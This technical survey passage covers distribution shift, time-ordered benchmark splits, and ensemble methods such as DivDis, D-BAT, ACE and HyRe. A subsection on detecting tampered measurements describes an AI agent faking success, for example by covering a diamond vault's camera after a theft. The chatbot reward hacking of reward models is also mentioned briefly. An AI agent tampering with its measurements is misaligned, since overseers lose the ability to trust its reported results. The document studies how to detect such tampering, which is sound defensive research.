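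The appropriate split depends on how the model will be used. *Beyond IID* (2026) gives the example of two people with the same bank transactions. Alice looks for fraud among past transactions, so a random split suits her. Bob wants to stop new fraud as it happens, so he needs a time-ordered split. A random split would overestimate how well some models will work for Bob, and a time-ordered split would underestimate how well they work for Alice.

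In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) examined 100 datasets from earlier tabular benchmarks. After excluding those with other problems, they found 53 that could contain drift, only 15 of which had timestamps. They then assembled eight industrial datasets with timestamps, four from public competitions and four from a large technology company. The tasks include predicting house prices, insurance purchases, restaurant cooking times and the weather.

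The table shows some of their results on time-ordered splits. MLP is a plain neural network, and MLP-PLR adds a learned encoding of numerical features. XGBoost builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. TabR and ModernNCA are retrieval models, which look up similar training examples for every prediction. RMSE is the root mean squared error, and AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

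| Model | Average rank, eight datasets | House prices, RMSE | Weather, RMSE | Insurance, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 5.0 | 0.2508 | 1.547 | 0.9500 |
| MLP ensemble | 4.1 | 0.2447 | 1.519 | 0.9503 |
| MLP-PLR | 3.8 | 0.2438 | 1.518 | 0.9621 |
| MLP-PLR ensemble | 2.4 | 0.2381 | 1.495 | 0.9629 |
| XGBoost | 2.9 | 0.2419 | 1.467 | 0.9601 |
| TabR | 6.0 | 0.2820 | 1.467 | 0.9487 |
| ModernNCA | 5.6 | 0.2593 | 1.506 | 0.9514 |

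Both ensembles beat their single versions on all eight datasets. If the ensembles average the same runs, this was guaranteed on the five regression datasets, because the RMSE of averaged predictions can't exceed the mean RMSE of the individual runs. Only the size of the gain is informative there. For MLP, the gain was 2.4% on house prices and 1.8% on weather, but no more than 0.2% on the other three.

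Rubachev and colleagues also compared these gains with those on an older benchmark. Ensembling outperformed MLP on both benchmarks. Retrieval had done consistently well on the older datasets, but the retrieval model TabR was worse than MLP on seven of the eight new ones. The new datasets also have many more features, some of them noisy or strongly correlated, so this doesn't establish that time is responsible. Either difference could make it harder to find useful neighbours.

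In a second experiment, Rubachev and colleagues changed only how the data were split. For each dataset, they made three time-ordered splits and three random ones of the same sizes, and trained four models 15 times on each. On six datasets, XGBoost's lead over the neural networks was smaller with time-ordered splits. They suggest that XGBoost may exploit similarities between training and test examples from the same time. With random splits, the retrieval model TabR beat MLP on cooking times and insurance, and beat XGBoost on weather. A researcher who used only random splits would therefore have overrated both XGBoost and retrieval.

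The four models did not include an averaged ensemble, so there is no direct measurement of how the gain from averaging differs between the splits. Two observations suggest the gain may be larger on later data. First, scores generally varied more between training runs on the time-ordered test sets. Second, Rubachev and colleagues plotted the spread of an ensemble's predictions over time, and on house prices and insurance the spread rose along with the error. The squared spread equals the gain in squared error, so the gain must have risen too, though perhaps not as a share of the error. Averaging the 15 MLP runs on each split would measure the difference directly without further training.

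### The validation split matters too

With a time-ordered test set, the earlier data can still be divided into training and validation sets in different ways. TabReD uses the latest part for validation, so the model never trains on the examples closest to the test period. Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, kept the test sets and changed only this division. They tried a random division and one of their own, which uses the earliest data for validation and the latest for training. The table shows each method's average improvement over its own result with TabReD's division. TabM is an ensemble of MLPs that share most of their parameters.

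| Method | Random division | Validation on the earliest data |
|---|---|---|
| MLP | 4.30% | 3.50% |
| MLP-PLR | 0.73% | 0.75% |
| TabM (ensemble) | 1.51% | 1.25% |
| TabR | 2.00% | 2.20% |
| ModernNCA | 2.53% | 2.49% |
| XGBoost | 1.79% | 2.06% |

With the random split, TabM's advantage over MLP shrinks by nearly three percentage points, while its advantage over MLP-PLR grows by almost one. Neither change comes from the test data. Cai and Ye say that retrieval models improved the most. This is true of the outlier-resistant average in their main figure, but in these averages MLP improved more than they did.

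Cai and Ye also separated two possible causes. Training on more recent data, with the same validation and test sets, improved three representative methods by 1.62% on average and ModernNCA by 2.19%. The larger gain makes sense for ModernNCA because it looks up training examples. Making the validation period more like the test period improved the three methods by 0.59% and TabM by 0.83%. Cai and Ye suggest that averaging reduces variance but can't correct a bias in validation. If every ensemble member stops training at a point that suits the wrong period, their average has the same bias. However, the difference between 0.59% and 0.83% is small and comes from only one ensemble method.

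The random division increased the standard deviation of the scores by 154% on average, compared with 17% for Cai and Ye's own division.

### Wild-Time

*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) compares 13 methods on five datasets that span several years or decades. Four of the datasets have one task each, which is to predict a student's gender from a yearbook portrait, land use from a satellite image, the topic of a news headline, or the field of a preprint from its title. The fifth contains hospital records and has two tasks, predicting readmission and predicting mortality.

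They evaluated the methods in two ways. The fixed split trains on everything up to a chosen date and reports the average score and the worst score over the later periods. The stream evaluation instead updates the model at each time step and tests it on the next few periods, as a company that regularly retrains its model would. (The order of examples within a period plays no role in either.)

The only ensemble method was stochastic weight averaging (SWA), which averages the parameters that a network passes through during a single training run. These are the average scores with the fixed split, where mortality is measured by AUC and the other tasks by accuracy:

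| Task | ERM, training period | ERM, later periods | SWA, later periods | Gain of SWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | 97.99 | 79.50 | 84.25 | 4.75 |
| Satellite images | 58.07 | 54.07 | 54.06 | −0.01 |
| Readmission | 73.00 | 61.33 | 59.10 | −2.23 |
| Mortality | 90.89 | 72.89 | 69.53 | −3.36 |
| News headlines | 79.40 | 70.42 | 70.98 | 0.56 |
| Preprint titles | 53.78 | 45.94 | 44.36 | −1.58 |

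Yao and colleagues conclude that no method, including SWA, is consistently more robust than ERM, and most of their stream results are consistent with this. The figures for SWA are noisy, though. Each comes from three training runs, and ERM's score on later yearbooks has a standard deviation of 6.2 points between runs, larger than SWA's gain.

That noise is also a reason to expect averaging independently trained models to help more than SWA. On yearbooks, ERM's standard deviation between runs rises from 1.4 points in the training period to 6.2 in later ones, and on mortality it rises from 0.6 to 9.0. SWA averages within one run, so it can't average out differences between runs. Ramé and colleagues found that models from separate runs make more diverse errors than models from one run. But on DomainBed, averaging along a single run gained 2.0 points over ERM, compared with 2.5 for averaging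 the predictions of 20 separate runs. Averaging within one run may therefore not fully explain SWA's poor results on Wild-Time. Finding out how much it matters would require training a deep ensemble on the same six tasks.

### Results from 2026

A single time-ordered split provides only one example of distribution shift, as does the single test hospital in Camelyon17. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) reports results for three models that predict whether a user will click on an item. At one start date, their AUCs were higher on a random split than on the next period's data by 0.0135, 0.0139 and 0.0141. At another date, the differences were −0.0002, 0.0008 and −0.0009. A researcher who tried only the second date might have concluded that random splits do not overstate AUC.

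At the first date, the random split raised all three models' scores by almost the same amount, so the gaps between them changed by no more than 0.0006. The effect on calibration error, which measures how far predicted probabilities are from observed frequencies, was less uniform. Calibration error on the random split was 55%, 55% and 74% of the error on later data at the first date, and 52%, 96% and 117% at the second. Whether the split affects a comparison can therefore depend on both the measure and the date.

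*Drift Happens* (2026) uses a more thorough design. It tests each model on held-out examples from the periods it trained on and on all examples from each later period. Testing an ensemble this way would show whether the gain from averaging grows or shrinks as the gap between the training and test periods widens.

*Beyond IID* has the broadest coverage, testing 11 models on 142 tabular datasets with random, time-ordered or grouped splits. Grouped splits keep all examples from one source, such as a hospital, on the same side of the split. For time-ordered tasks, it tests from several start dates. It mainly examines whether tabular foundation models, which are pretrained on many tables and learn a new task from examples given as input, work on data that are not i.i.d. These models remained competitive on time-ordered data with up to 100,000 rows, but older methods did better on grouped data.

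These results are weak evidence about the effect of averaging. Each dataset uses the split that suits its application, so a difference between random and time-ordered tasks may come from the datasets themselves. The older methods were also tuned and ensembled, while the foundation models were not, so the older methods' lead on grouped data may partly come from averaging.

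## Ensembles trained to disagree on unlabelled target data

Averaging removes only the errors that an ensemble's members don't share. If a shortcut predicts every training label, independently trained networks tend to learn the same shortcut, and their average relies on it too. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) tested this on Waterbirds after removing every bird on the wrong background from the training set. An ordinary ensemble of two networks had a worst-group accuracy of 34.8%, worse than guessing. Their method, DivDis, reached 82.4% by also training its two members to disagree on unlabelled target images.

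How much the ensemble's members should disagree depends on the target data's mix rate, the share of examples on which the intended feature and the shortcut predict different labels. DivDis and competing methods rely on different assumptions about this rate.

### When every training label fits two features

Group DRO and similar methods need training examples on which the shortcut fails, such as the few birds on the wrong background in the original Waterbirds. Without those examples, the background perfectly predicts the type of bird, so a model that recognises backgrounds fits the training labels as well as one that recognises birds. More source data can't distinguish the two models, because both would also classify every new source image correctly.

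Lee and colleagues mention a chest X-ray dataset in which many patients with a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) already have a thin drain in their chest as treatment. A classifier can learn to detect the drain, and it then does badly on untreated patients. If every positive training image showed a drain, the labels would fit either the drain or the collapsed lung.

Unlabelled target images can help because some may show a collapsed lung without a drain. On those images, a model that detects drains and one that detects collapsed lungs give different answers. Disagreement methods therefore train several models that all fit the source labels but disagree on the unlabelled target sample, then use a little extra information to choose one.

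### DivDis and D-BAT

DivDis trains one network with two or more heads, which are separate output layers on top of shared ones. It minimises

$$\sum_i L_{\text{source}}(h_i) \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{i \neq j} I(\hat y_i; \hat y_j) \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_i D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p(\hat y_i)\,\|\,p(y)\bigr).$$

The first term is the ordinary loss of each head $h_i$ on the labelled source data. The second is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the target sample,

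$$I(\hat y_i; \hat y_j) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p_i(a)\,p_j(b)},$$

where $p(a,b)$ is the share of target images on which head $i$ predicts class $a$ and head $j$ predicts class $b$, and $p_i(a)$ and $p_j(b)$ are the shares for each head alone. It is zero when the predictions are independent, so that knowing one head's answer doesn't help to guess the other's. The third term keeps each head's class proportions close to a chosen $p(y)$, usually the source proportions, so that no head assigns the whole target sample to one class.

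Lee and colleagues ask for independence between heads rather than maximum disagreement, because a head that reverses another head's answer on every target image disagrees with it completely but still uses the same feature.

By default, DivDis obtains labels for the 16 target images on which the heads differ most, and keeps the head that gets more of them right. With two heads and binary labels, exactly one head is right wherever they disagree. If they disagree on a share $d$ of the target images and the first head is right on a share $a$ of those, its accuracy on the target minus the second head's is $d(2a - 1)$. Labels for images on which the heads agree would add nothing to the comparison. However, the 16 images with the largest differences are not a random sample of the disagreements. If they all come from one burst of a camera trap, their labels may be only as informative as one or two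 independent labels.

D-BAT, which Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, developed at the same time, trains separate models one after another. The first is an ordinary ERM model. Write $h_1(x)$ and $h_2(x)$ for the probabilities that the two models give to class 1. The second model minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\Bigl(\sum_{\text{source}} \ell(h_2(x), y) + \alpha \sum_{\text{unlabelled}} A(x)\Bigr), \qquad A(x) = -\log\bigl[h_1(x)(1 - h_2(x)) + (1 - h_1(x))\,h_2(x)\bigr],$$

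where $N$ is the number of source examples and $\alpha$ sets the weight of disagreement. The term in square brackets is the chance that the models would give different answers if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. If both models give class 1 a probability of 90%, the penalty $A$ is 1.7. If one says 90% and the other 10%, it is 0.2. Pagliardini and colleagues also tried training both models at once but found this unstable.

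### An example with 100 images

D-BAT's penalty is lowest when the two models disagree on every unlabelled image. DivDis's penalty is lowest when its two heads make independent predictions, so they disagree on half the images if each head predicts the two classes equally often.

In a set of 100 unlabelled images with a mix rate of 0.1, the shortcut and the intended feature disagree on 10 images. A first head that has learned the shortcut gets those 10 wrong, and a perfect second head would disagree with it on exactly those 10. If the second head instead disagrees on 50 images, the first head is right on at least 40 of them, so the second head makes at least 40 errors. If it disagrees on all 100, it makes 90 errors. In general, a second head that disagrees with the first on $D$ images makes at least $|D - R|$ errors, where $R$ is the number of images on which the features disagree.

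| Mix rate | Errors of the first head | Fewest errors if the second head disagrees on 50 | Errors if it disagrees on all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 40 | 90 |
| 0.25 | 25 | 25 | 75 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 0.75 | 75 | 25 | 25 |
| 1.0 | 100 | 50 | 0 |

At a mix rate of 0.1, the first head is more accurate, so correctly choosing between the heads keeps the shortcut and gives no improvement over ERM.

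These are the errors of a head that satisfies the disagreement penalty completely. In practice, the source loss discourages this disagreement on the 90 ordinary images, because they look like training images. A small $\alpha$ or $\lambda_1$ therefore makes the problem less severe, but it also does less to steer the head away from the shortcut.

The mix rate matters during training. Once a head has learned the intended feature, it predicts correctly at any mix rate, so later drift in the mix does not reduce its accuracy.

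If the first head assigns a share $a$ of the target images to class 1 and the second assigns a share $b$, independent heads disagree on a share $a(1-b) + (1-a)b$. With 5% collapsed lungs and 5% drains, they disagree on only 9.5% of the images, rather than half. The best mix rate for DivDis therefore also depends on the class proportions in the target.

### Unlabelled data from somewhere else

Pagliardini and colleagues tested D-BAT with unlabelled data from the test distribution and from other distributions. Two of their datasets join a handwritten 0 or 1 from MNIST to a picture of a garment or a vehicle. The digit and the second picture always indicate the same class in training, but only the second picture determines the label in the test. For the unlabelled data from other distributions, they used other garments, other CIFAR-10 classes such as frogs and cats, and, for Camelyon17, images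 from the validation hospital.

| Dataset | ERM | D-BAT, unlabelled data from the test distribution | D-BAT, unlabelled data from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits and clothing | 52.9 | 94.8 | 89.0 |
| Digits and vehicles | 50.0 | 73.3 | 58.0 |
| Camelyon17 | 80.3 | 93.1 | 88.8 |

Both columns use the same test data, so comparing them directly tests whether the adaptation sample has to come from the target. When it comes from elsewhere, D-BAT's gain falls from 23.3 to 8.0 points on vehicles and from 12.8 to 8.5 on Camelyon17. The Camelyon17 drop is less certain because that test set has only ten slides. On Office-Home, a set of photographs and drawings of household objects, a single D-BAT model gained less than a point over ERM with either kind of unlabelled data.

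DivDis reached 90.4% on Camelyon17. Lee and colleagues say they used the benchmark's unlabelled validation set, which comes from a different hospital than the test data. They compared DivDis with Noisy Student (86.7%) and four weaker methods, but not with SwAV, which scored 91.4% in WILDS 2.0 using images from the test hospital.

Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that a poor choice of unlabelled data can also create a new shortcut. Suppose the target hospital's scanner gives its images a slight tint. A second model could match the first model's predictions on untinted images and reverse them on tinted ones. It would fit every source label and disagree on every target image without learning anything new about the disease. Clustering makes this easier because images from one hospital or camera share many such marks.

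*Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) proposes a training method that needs no separate unlabelled sample to make ensemble members disagree.

### Changing the mix rate

In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) examined how the mix rate affects both methods. They reported a "spurious ratio", which is one minus the mix rate. To compare the loss functions alone, they also built a version of DivDis that trains its models in sequence, as D-BAT does.

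Their Proposition 1 concerns points in a square. The true class depends on whether a point is left or right of the vertical axis, and the shortcut depends on whether it is above or below the horizontal axis. The training points come from the upper left and lower right quarters, where the two rules agree. Each model's decision boundary is a straight line through the centre, and the first model has learned the shortcut.

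| Unlabelled points | Mix rate | Second model, D-BAT | Second model, sequential DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the other two quarters | 1.0 | the true rule | a diagonal halfway between the two rules |
| All four quarters equally | 0.5 | the shortcut reversed | the true rule |

With all four quarters, D-BAT's second model gets every training point wrong. The proof assumes completely confident models, for which a single agreement on an unlabelled point makes the penalty infinite, so the source loss can't outweigh it. In the paper's experiments with finite samples, the line turned gradually as the mix rate changed.

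For mix rates $r$ between 0.5 and 1, the proof shows that the sequential DivDis model misses the true rule by an angle of $\arctan(2 - 1/r)$. The angle is 34 degrees at $r = 0.75$, where the model misclassifies a sixth of the points in the whole square, and 45 degrees at $r = 1$, where it misclassifies a quarter.

Benoit and colleagues then varied the mix rate of the unlabelled data on the paired images of digits and vehicles, using a small convolutional network. They kept the test set balanced, at a mix rate of 0.5, so only the unlabelled data changed. D-BAT did best at a mix rate of 1 and DivDis at 0.5. Away from these values, accuracy fell by up to 30 points. Both methods dropped to chance as the mix rate approached zero, which is unavoidable because the unlabelled data then contain no image that distinguishes the two features. Choosing the best $\alpha$ separately for each mix rate did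 not remove the pattern.

D-BAT therefore did best with an adaptation sample that did not match the test data. For this method, it matters more that the unlabelled data suit the loss function than that they come from the target distribution. A practitioner who can choose which unlabelled images to collect might prefer ones on which the suspected shortcut fails. Benoit and colleagues suggest collecting data with a specific ratio as one remedy.

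Differences were much smaller on a version of CelebA in which hair colour and gender coincide in training:

| Mix rate of the unlabelled data | D-BAT | Sequential DivDis |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 84.6 | 84.8 |
| 0.5 | 82.8 | 86.1 |
| 0 | 74.6 | 73.2 |

The class proportions may explain this. On a similar version of CelebA with a mix rate of 1, nearly all the target images show dark-haired women, so the two correct heads would almost always predict "dark-haired" and "woman". Predictions that hardly vary are nearly independent, even though the features disagree on every image. DivDis and D-BAT would therefore both give the correct pair of heads a low penalty.

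### More models and different networks

Benoit and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from training more than two models, though one might expect a larger ensemble to eventually include a model that learns the right feature. On Waterbirds with complete correlation, D-BAT's best model had a worst-group accuracy of 57.1% with two, three, four or five models. DivDis stayed between 48.4% and 51.7%, and its performance dropped with many more heads, such as 64. An oracle always picked the best model in these experiments, so a poor choice at the second stage can't explain the lack of improvement.

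They also prove that disagreement alone guarantees very little. Suppose there are two unlabelled images, both of class 0. Three models could label them (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Any two of these models disagree on at least one image, but none labels more than one correctly. They extend this to $2n - 1$ models on $n$ images, none of them more than 50% accurate. Whether the second model learns something useful therefore depends on which features the network learns easily.

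On Waterbirds and Office-Home, replacing the best combination of architecture and pretraining with the second best lowered performance by up to 20 points. ImageNet accuracy did not reliably predict which combination would work.

In another experiment, Benoit and colleagues showed that the best network depends on the unlabelled data. They split the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two sets of five and used the set as the true label. They also labelled the images in two other ways, one easy for a plain neural network (MLP) to learn and the other easy for ResNet18, a convolutional network. The training set contained only images on which all three labellings agree, so each of the other two was a perfect shortcut. They built two unlabelled samples and trained D-BAT with each.

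| Unlabelled sample | MLP | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| MLP's shortcut always wrong, ResNet18's wrong half the time | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| MLP's shortcut wrong half the time, ResNet18's always wrong | 55.4% | 77.0% |

D-BAT works well when the first model's shortcut is always wrong on the unlabelled data, so its accuracy depends on which shortcut the network learns first. The same sample has a mix rate of 1 for one network and 0.5 for the other. Judging whether a sample suits D-BAT requires knowing what the first model has learned as well as where the sample came from.

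The high scores may exaggerate what the networks learned, because the test images came from the same distribution as the unlabelled ones. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026), which evaluates methods for reading concepts from language models' internal states, points out that when a correlation is fully reversed, the reversed shortcut predicts the target perfectly. It treats a test with a fully reversed correlation as a stress test rather than a measure of validity. A D-BAT model that reversed the shortcut only on images unlike the training set would also score 100% here. Testing the same models on a balanced set would show whether that happened.

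### ACE: disagreement on selected images

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, replace the fixed amount of disagreement with a lower bound that the user sets. Armstrong and co-author Rebecca Gorman belong to Aligned AI, a company that partly funded the work, and the paper describes the method as patent pending.

With two heads and binary labels, each training step on the target data works as follows:

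1. For every unlabelled image in the batch, compute the probability that the first head says 0 and the second says 1, which is $(1 - h_1(x))\,h_2(x)$.
2. Select the $k$ images with the highest values, where $k$ is the batch size times the lower bound for this kind of disagreement.
3. Do the same for the opposite disagreement, using $h_1(x)(1 - h_2(x))$.
4. Train the heads as if these answers were the true labels, and leave the other images alone.

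Writing $T_{01}$ and $T_{10}$ for the two selections, the loss on the target data is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{x \in T_{01}}\bigl[-\log(1 - h_1(x)) - \log h_2(x)\bigr] + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{x \in T_{10}}\bigl[-\log h_1(x) - \log(1 - h_2(x))\bigr].$$

The heads become more confident in their disagreement where they already disagree most. The bound starts at zero and rises during training so that the first selections don't lock in disagreements that are mostly due to chance.

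With 100 images, a mix rate of 0.1 and a bound of 0.1, ACE trains the two heads to disagree on 10 images. A perfect pair of heads can do this without error if each kind of disagreement accounts for five images. If the split is eight and two, the equal version of ACE still selects five of each, which forces three errors. For unbalanced datasets, Daniels and colleagues therefore use a version that selects the 10 most likely disagreements of either kind.

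They prove that a perfect pair of heads reaches the lowest possible loss whenever the bound doesn't exceed the true rate for either kind of disagreement. With DivDis, a perfect pair reaches the lowest loss only at the mix rate that makes the two features independent, and with D-BAT only at a mix rate of 1. They call a loss "proper" if a perfect pair minimizes it. They note that a proper loss isn't enough to make a method work, because ERM's loss is proper too.

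The proof applies to the whole target sample, but training uses batches of 64 unlabelled images. With a bound of 0.1, ACE selects three images per batch for each kind of disagreement. Even if 5% of the whole sample belongs to each kind and the batches are random, a batch has fewer than three images of a given kind about 37% of the time. The loss then forces an error even though the bound is correct for the whole sample. If each batch came from one camera or one day, many batches might contain no suitable image. Shuffling would largely prevent this, but only when the whole sample is available before training.

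### Tests of ACE

Daniels and colleagues varied the target's mix rate from 0.1 to 1.0 on six datasets with complete correlation. Three are simple constructions, such as paired digits and vehicles, and the others are versions of Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. They measured the gain over ERM in the average accuracy on both labels, for example bird and background. They compared ACE with bounds of 0.1 and 0.5 with the older methods:

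- With a bound of 0.1, ACE did best of all at a mix rate of 0.1, but its accuracy fell as the mix rate rose.
- With a bound of 0.5, it did best at mix rates of 0.5 and above and poorly below.
- DivDis had its best results at 0.5 and D-BAT at 1.0, as the theory predicts.

A lower bound of 0.1 is correct at every mix rate in this experiment, but it worked well only when the mix rate was near 0.1. When the features disagree on half the images, a loss that uses only a tenth of the images gives the heads little guidance on the rest. The bound has to be close to the true mix rate, so ACE still depends on knowing roughly how often the features disagree in the target data.

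For all the methods, Daniels and colleagues used labelled test data to decide which head to score on which label. The sweep therefore measures how well the heads separate the two features, not how often a user would pick the right head.

The comparison may also be unfair to D-BAT. Daniels and colleagues gave its disagreement term a weight between 0.01 and 0.3, although they report that its developers found values between 0.0001 and 0.01 effective. They tuned the weight at mix rates close to each dataset's default, usually about 0.5, using a validation loss that they consider less suitable for D-BAT.

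A separate experiment used the original Waterbirds, where the correlation is incomplete:

| Method | Average accuracy, bird | Average accuracy, background | Worst-group accuracy, bird | Worst-group accuracy with background labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, bound 0.5 | 92.8 | 90.7 | 70.9 | 75.6 |
| DivDis | 91.0 | 72.9 | 67.7 | 66.9 |
| ACE, bound 0.1 | 88.9 | 74.0 | 53.9 | 54.3 |
| D-BAT | 60.2 | 68.7 | 33.1 | 50.3 |
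| ERM | 84.7 | 63.1 | 51.1 | not run |

In the last column, the second head learned from background labels instead of bird labels on the source data. ACE's clearest advantage is on the background, where it beats DivDis by almost 18 points. The difference in worst-group accuracy on birds is only 3.2 points, and DivDis's standard deviation there is 8.1.

The baselines are weak. ERM's worst-group accuracy is 51.1%, far below the 85.5% that Idrissi and colleagues reached by tuning ERM with group labels. Their result is also higher than any worst-group score in this table. Lee and colleagues reported 81.0% for DivDis without using group labels for tuning, compared with 67.7% here. Pagliardini and colleagues reported an average accuracy of 88.7% for D-BAT on birds, compared with 60.2% here, and part of that difference probably comes from the large disagreement weight. The Waterbirds test set also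 has balanced backgrounds, so its mix rate is 0.5, which suits DivDis and the higher of ACE's two bounds.

To choose the bound without target labels, Daniels and colleagues suggest training ACE with many bounds and comparing the loss on held-out source and unlabelled target data. In theory, this loss stays about the same until the bound exceeds the true mix rate, then rises. Across four image datasets, this signal was very strong for the artificial ones and moderate for Waterbirds and CelebA. Their rule picks the highest bound whose loss is within the lowest 20%, but they call this threshold ad hoc and say they chose it using the true mix rate and the test results. The rule's success on the same datasets is therefore weak evidence that it would work on new ones. It also requires many training runs.

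Lee and colleagues found that source accuracy was a good guide for tuning DivDis on the original Waterbirds. But when the shortcut and the label were completely correlated, Daniels and colleagues found no relation between DivDis's source loss and its test accuracy, which makes sense because a model that uses only the shortcut already has a perfect source score. Source loss alone would therefore not be enough to tune DivDis in that setting.

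### Detecting tampered measurements

Daniels and colleagues also applied ACE to measurement-tampering detection. An AI agent performs a task, and several measurements indicate whether the outcome was good. The agent may tamper with the measurements instead of achieving the outcome, so the detector has to tell real successes from fake ones. For example, an agent that guards a diamond might cover the camera after a theft.

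This fits the two-feature problem closely. The intended feature is whether the outcome was actually good, and the shortcut is whether all the measurements are positive. On trusted data, where no tampering occurs, the two always agree. On the untrusted data, about 10% of examples are fake successes.

The agent never tampers when the outcome is good, so the two features can disagree only when the measurements are positive and the outcome is bad. ACE therefore selects only examples of this kind. This also makes it possible to choose the right head without labels, because it is the one trained to predict "bad" on those examples.

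On two datasets from an existing benchmark, with language models of 350 million and 1 billion parameters, a probe for evidence of tampering performed best, with AUCs of 0.985 and 0.961. The probe learns from untrusted examples whose measurements contradict each other. ACE came within 0.01 of the probe on the first dataset. On the second, ACE scored lower than the probe but substantially higher than two simple baselines. DivDis also beat the baselines on both datasets, although the low rate of fake successes would seem to disadvantage it.

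ACE ignores the untrusted measurements, so it might still work if an agent tampered so skilfully that its measurements never contradicted each other, but the experiment did not include such an agent. Daniels and colleagues caution against comparing their figures with the benchmark's original ones, in which the probe's AUC was only 0.95 and 0.86. They suspect the gap comes from differences in how the underlying models started training.

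The untrusted examples are also generally harder than the trusted ones, so two heads may disagree because an example is difficult rather than because someone tampered with it. The bound of 0.1 matched the actual rate of fake successes almost exactly, but if only 2% of examples were fake, the same bound would train the detector to reject about eight genuine examples in every hundred. Daniels and colleagues report results for only one rate of tampering, so the experiment doesn't show how much accuracy ACE would lose if the agent tampered less often.

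## Reweighting an ensemble with a few labelled target examples

DivDis uses its target labels to choose one head and discards the other, whereas HyRe (Hypothesis Reweighting) keeps every head and uses the labels to weight them. Lee and colleagues introduced HyRe in 2024 in *Test-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, a paper they later revised and retitled. They intend it mainly for personalisation, where a user labels one to five examples and the model adapts immediately.

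With so few labels, it matters a lot where the labelled examples come from. HyRe adapts to whatever they have in common, and if they all come from one slide or one week, the rest of the target data may not share it.

### How HyRe sets the weights

HyRe attaches about 100 small heads to one shared network and trains them together on the same source data. Each head adds a trainable part to a fixed part with random parameters. On the source data, the trainable part learns to compensate for the random one. On other inputs it may not, so the heads give different answers there. 100 heads add only 0.03% to the parameter count of a model with 2 billion parameters.

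The rest happens at test time, without further training:

1. Give each of the $K$ heads a weight of $1/K$.
2. Pick an unlabelled target example, either at random or where the heads disagree most, and obtain its label.
3. Add 1 to the cumulative loss $L_k$ of every head that got it wrong. (For regression, add the squared error.)
4. Set the weights to $w_k = \exp(-L_k)/\sum_j \exp(-L_j)$.
5. Repeat until the labels run out, then predict $\sum_k w_k f_k(x)$ for every new input $x$, where $f_k$ is the prediction of head $k$.

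A head with two fewer mistakes than another gets 7.4 times the weight, whether the sample has five labels or 500.

Weighting heads by their error counts works better than weighting them by cross-entropy, the usual training loss, because one confidently wrong answer can raise a head's cross-entropy so much that it loses almost all its weight. On a dataset of questions that a chatbot should refuse to answer, ten labels raised accuracy from 58.6% to 71.3% with error counts but only to 62.3% with cross-entropy.

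### Results on distribution shift

Lee and colleagues tested HyRe on five WILDS datasets. By default it used 32 target labels, chosen by disagreement.

| Dataset and score | Equal weights | HyRe |
|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, accuracy | 71.5 | 75.2 |
| CivilComments, worst-group accuracy | 58.1 | 58.1 |
| Amazon, 10th-percentile accuracy | 54.2 | 54.2 |
| FMoW, worst-region accuracy | 32.8 | 32.8 |
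| iWildCam, macro F1 | 30.9 | 31.0 |

The only clear gain was on Camelyon17, where the standard deviations were 3.4 and 5.3 points and the test set has ten slides. With four or eight labels there, HyRe did better than fine-tuning the network on the same labels, but fine-tuning did better with more labels. On three small regression datasets, HyRe reduced the error of an ensemble of separate networks by 5.5%, 0.6% and 0.4%.

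Lee and colleagues suspect that HyRe failed on the other four WILDS datasets because no combination of their heads suited the target. Reweighting can only favour behaviour that some head already has. On Amazon, HyRe may also have failed because it used one set of weights for all 1,334 test reviewers, who differ in how they rate products. Setting the weights separately for each reviewer, using labels for a few of that reviewer's 75 reviews, would be closer to the personalisation HyRe is meant for.

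### Results on preferences

A reward model scores a chatbot's answers, and developers train it on pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one. RewardBench measures how often a reward model scores the right answer higher, across 27 datasets on topics such as chat, safety and reasoning. Lee and colleagues added heads to existing reward models and weighted the heads separately for each dataset.

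| Version | Accuracy, 2 billion parameters | Accuracy, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | 88.4 | 94.0 |
| Heads with equal weights | 87.1 | 94.0 |
| HyRe, 1 label per dataset | 86.5 | 94.3 |
| HyRe, 5 labels per dataset | 88.5 | 94.7 |
| HyRe, 10 labels per dataset | 89.7 | 95.0 |
| Best weights, chosen on the test data | 93.1 | 97.2 |

For the smaller model, reweighting the ensemble with one label made it worse than weighting the heads equally, and reweighting with five labels beat the original model by only 0.1 points. The last row shows that much better weights exist, so the heads are not the main limit here.

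Accuracy also varies around these averages, depending on which examples a user labels. On the dataset of questions to refuse, its standard deviation after ten labels was 6.3 points.

Lee and colleagues report a 20% improvement in accuracy across 32 preference datasets, including those in RewardBench. The evidence about individual users is indirect. One collection simulates readers at five levels of education with answers from GPT-4, and another uses synthetic personas. Most of the tests use fixed pairs of answers. In one exception, the reward model picked the best of several summaries, and its win rate was 63.5% with 16 labels and 61.4% with equal weights. None of the tests trains a chatbot against the reward model, so they don't measure reward hacking, where a chatbot learns to produce answers that the reward model overrates.

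### When all the labels come from one source

In two of the experiments, the labels and the test data came from different sources. For one of them, Lee and colleagues took the labels from a dataset about either helpfulness or harmlessness and scored the ensemble on both.

| Source of the labels | Accuracy on helpfulness | Accuracy on harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| No labels, equal weights | 66.3 | 50.9 |
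| Helpfulness | 68.4 | 51.2 |
| Harmlessness | 64.2 | 57.7 |

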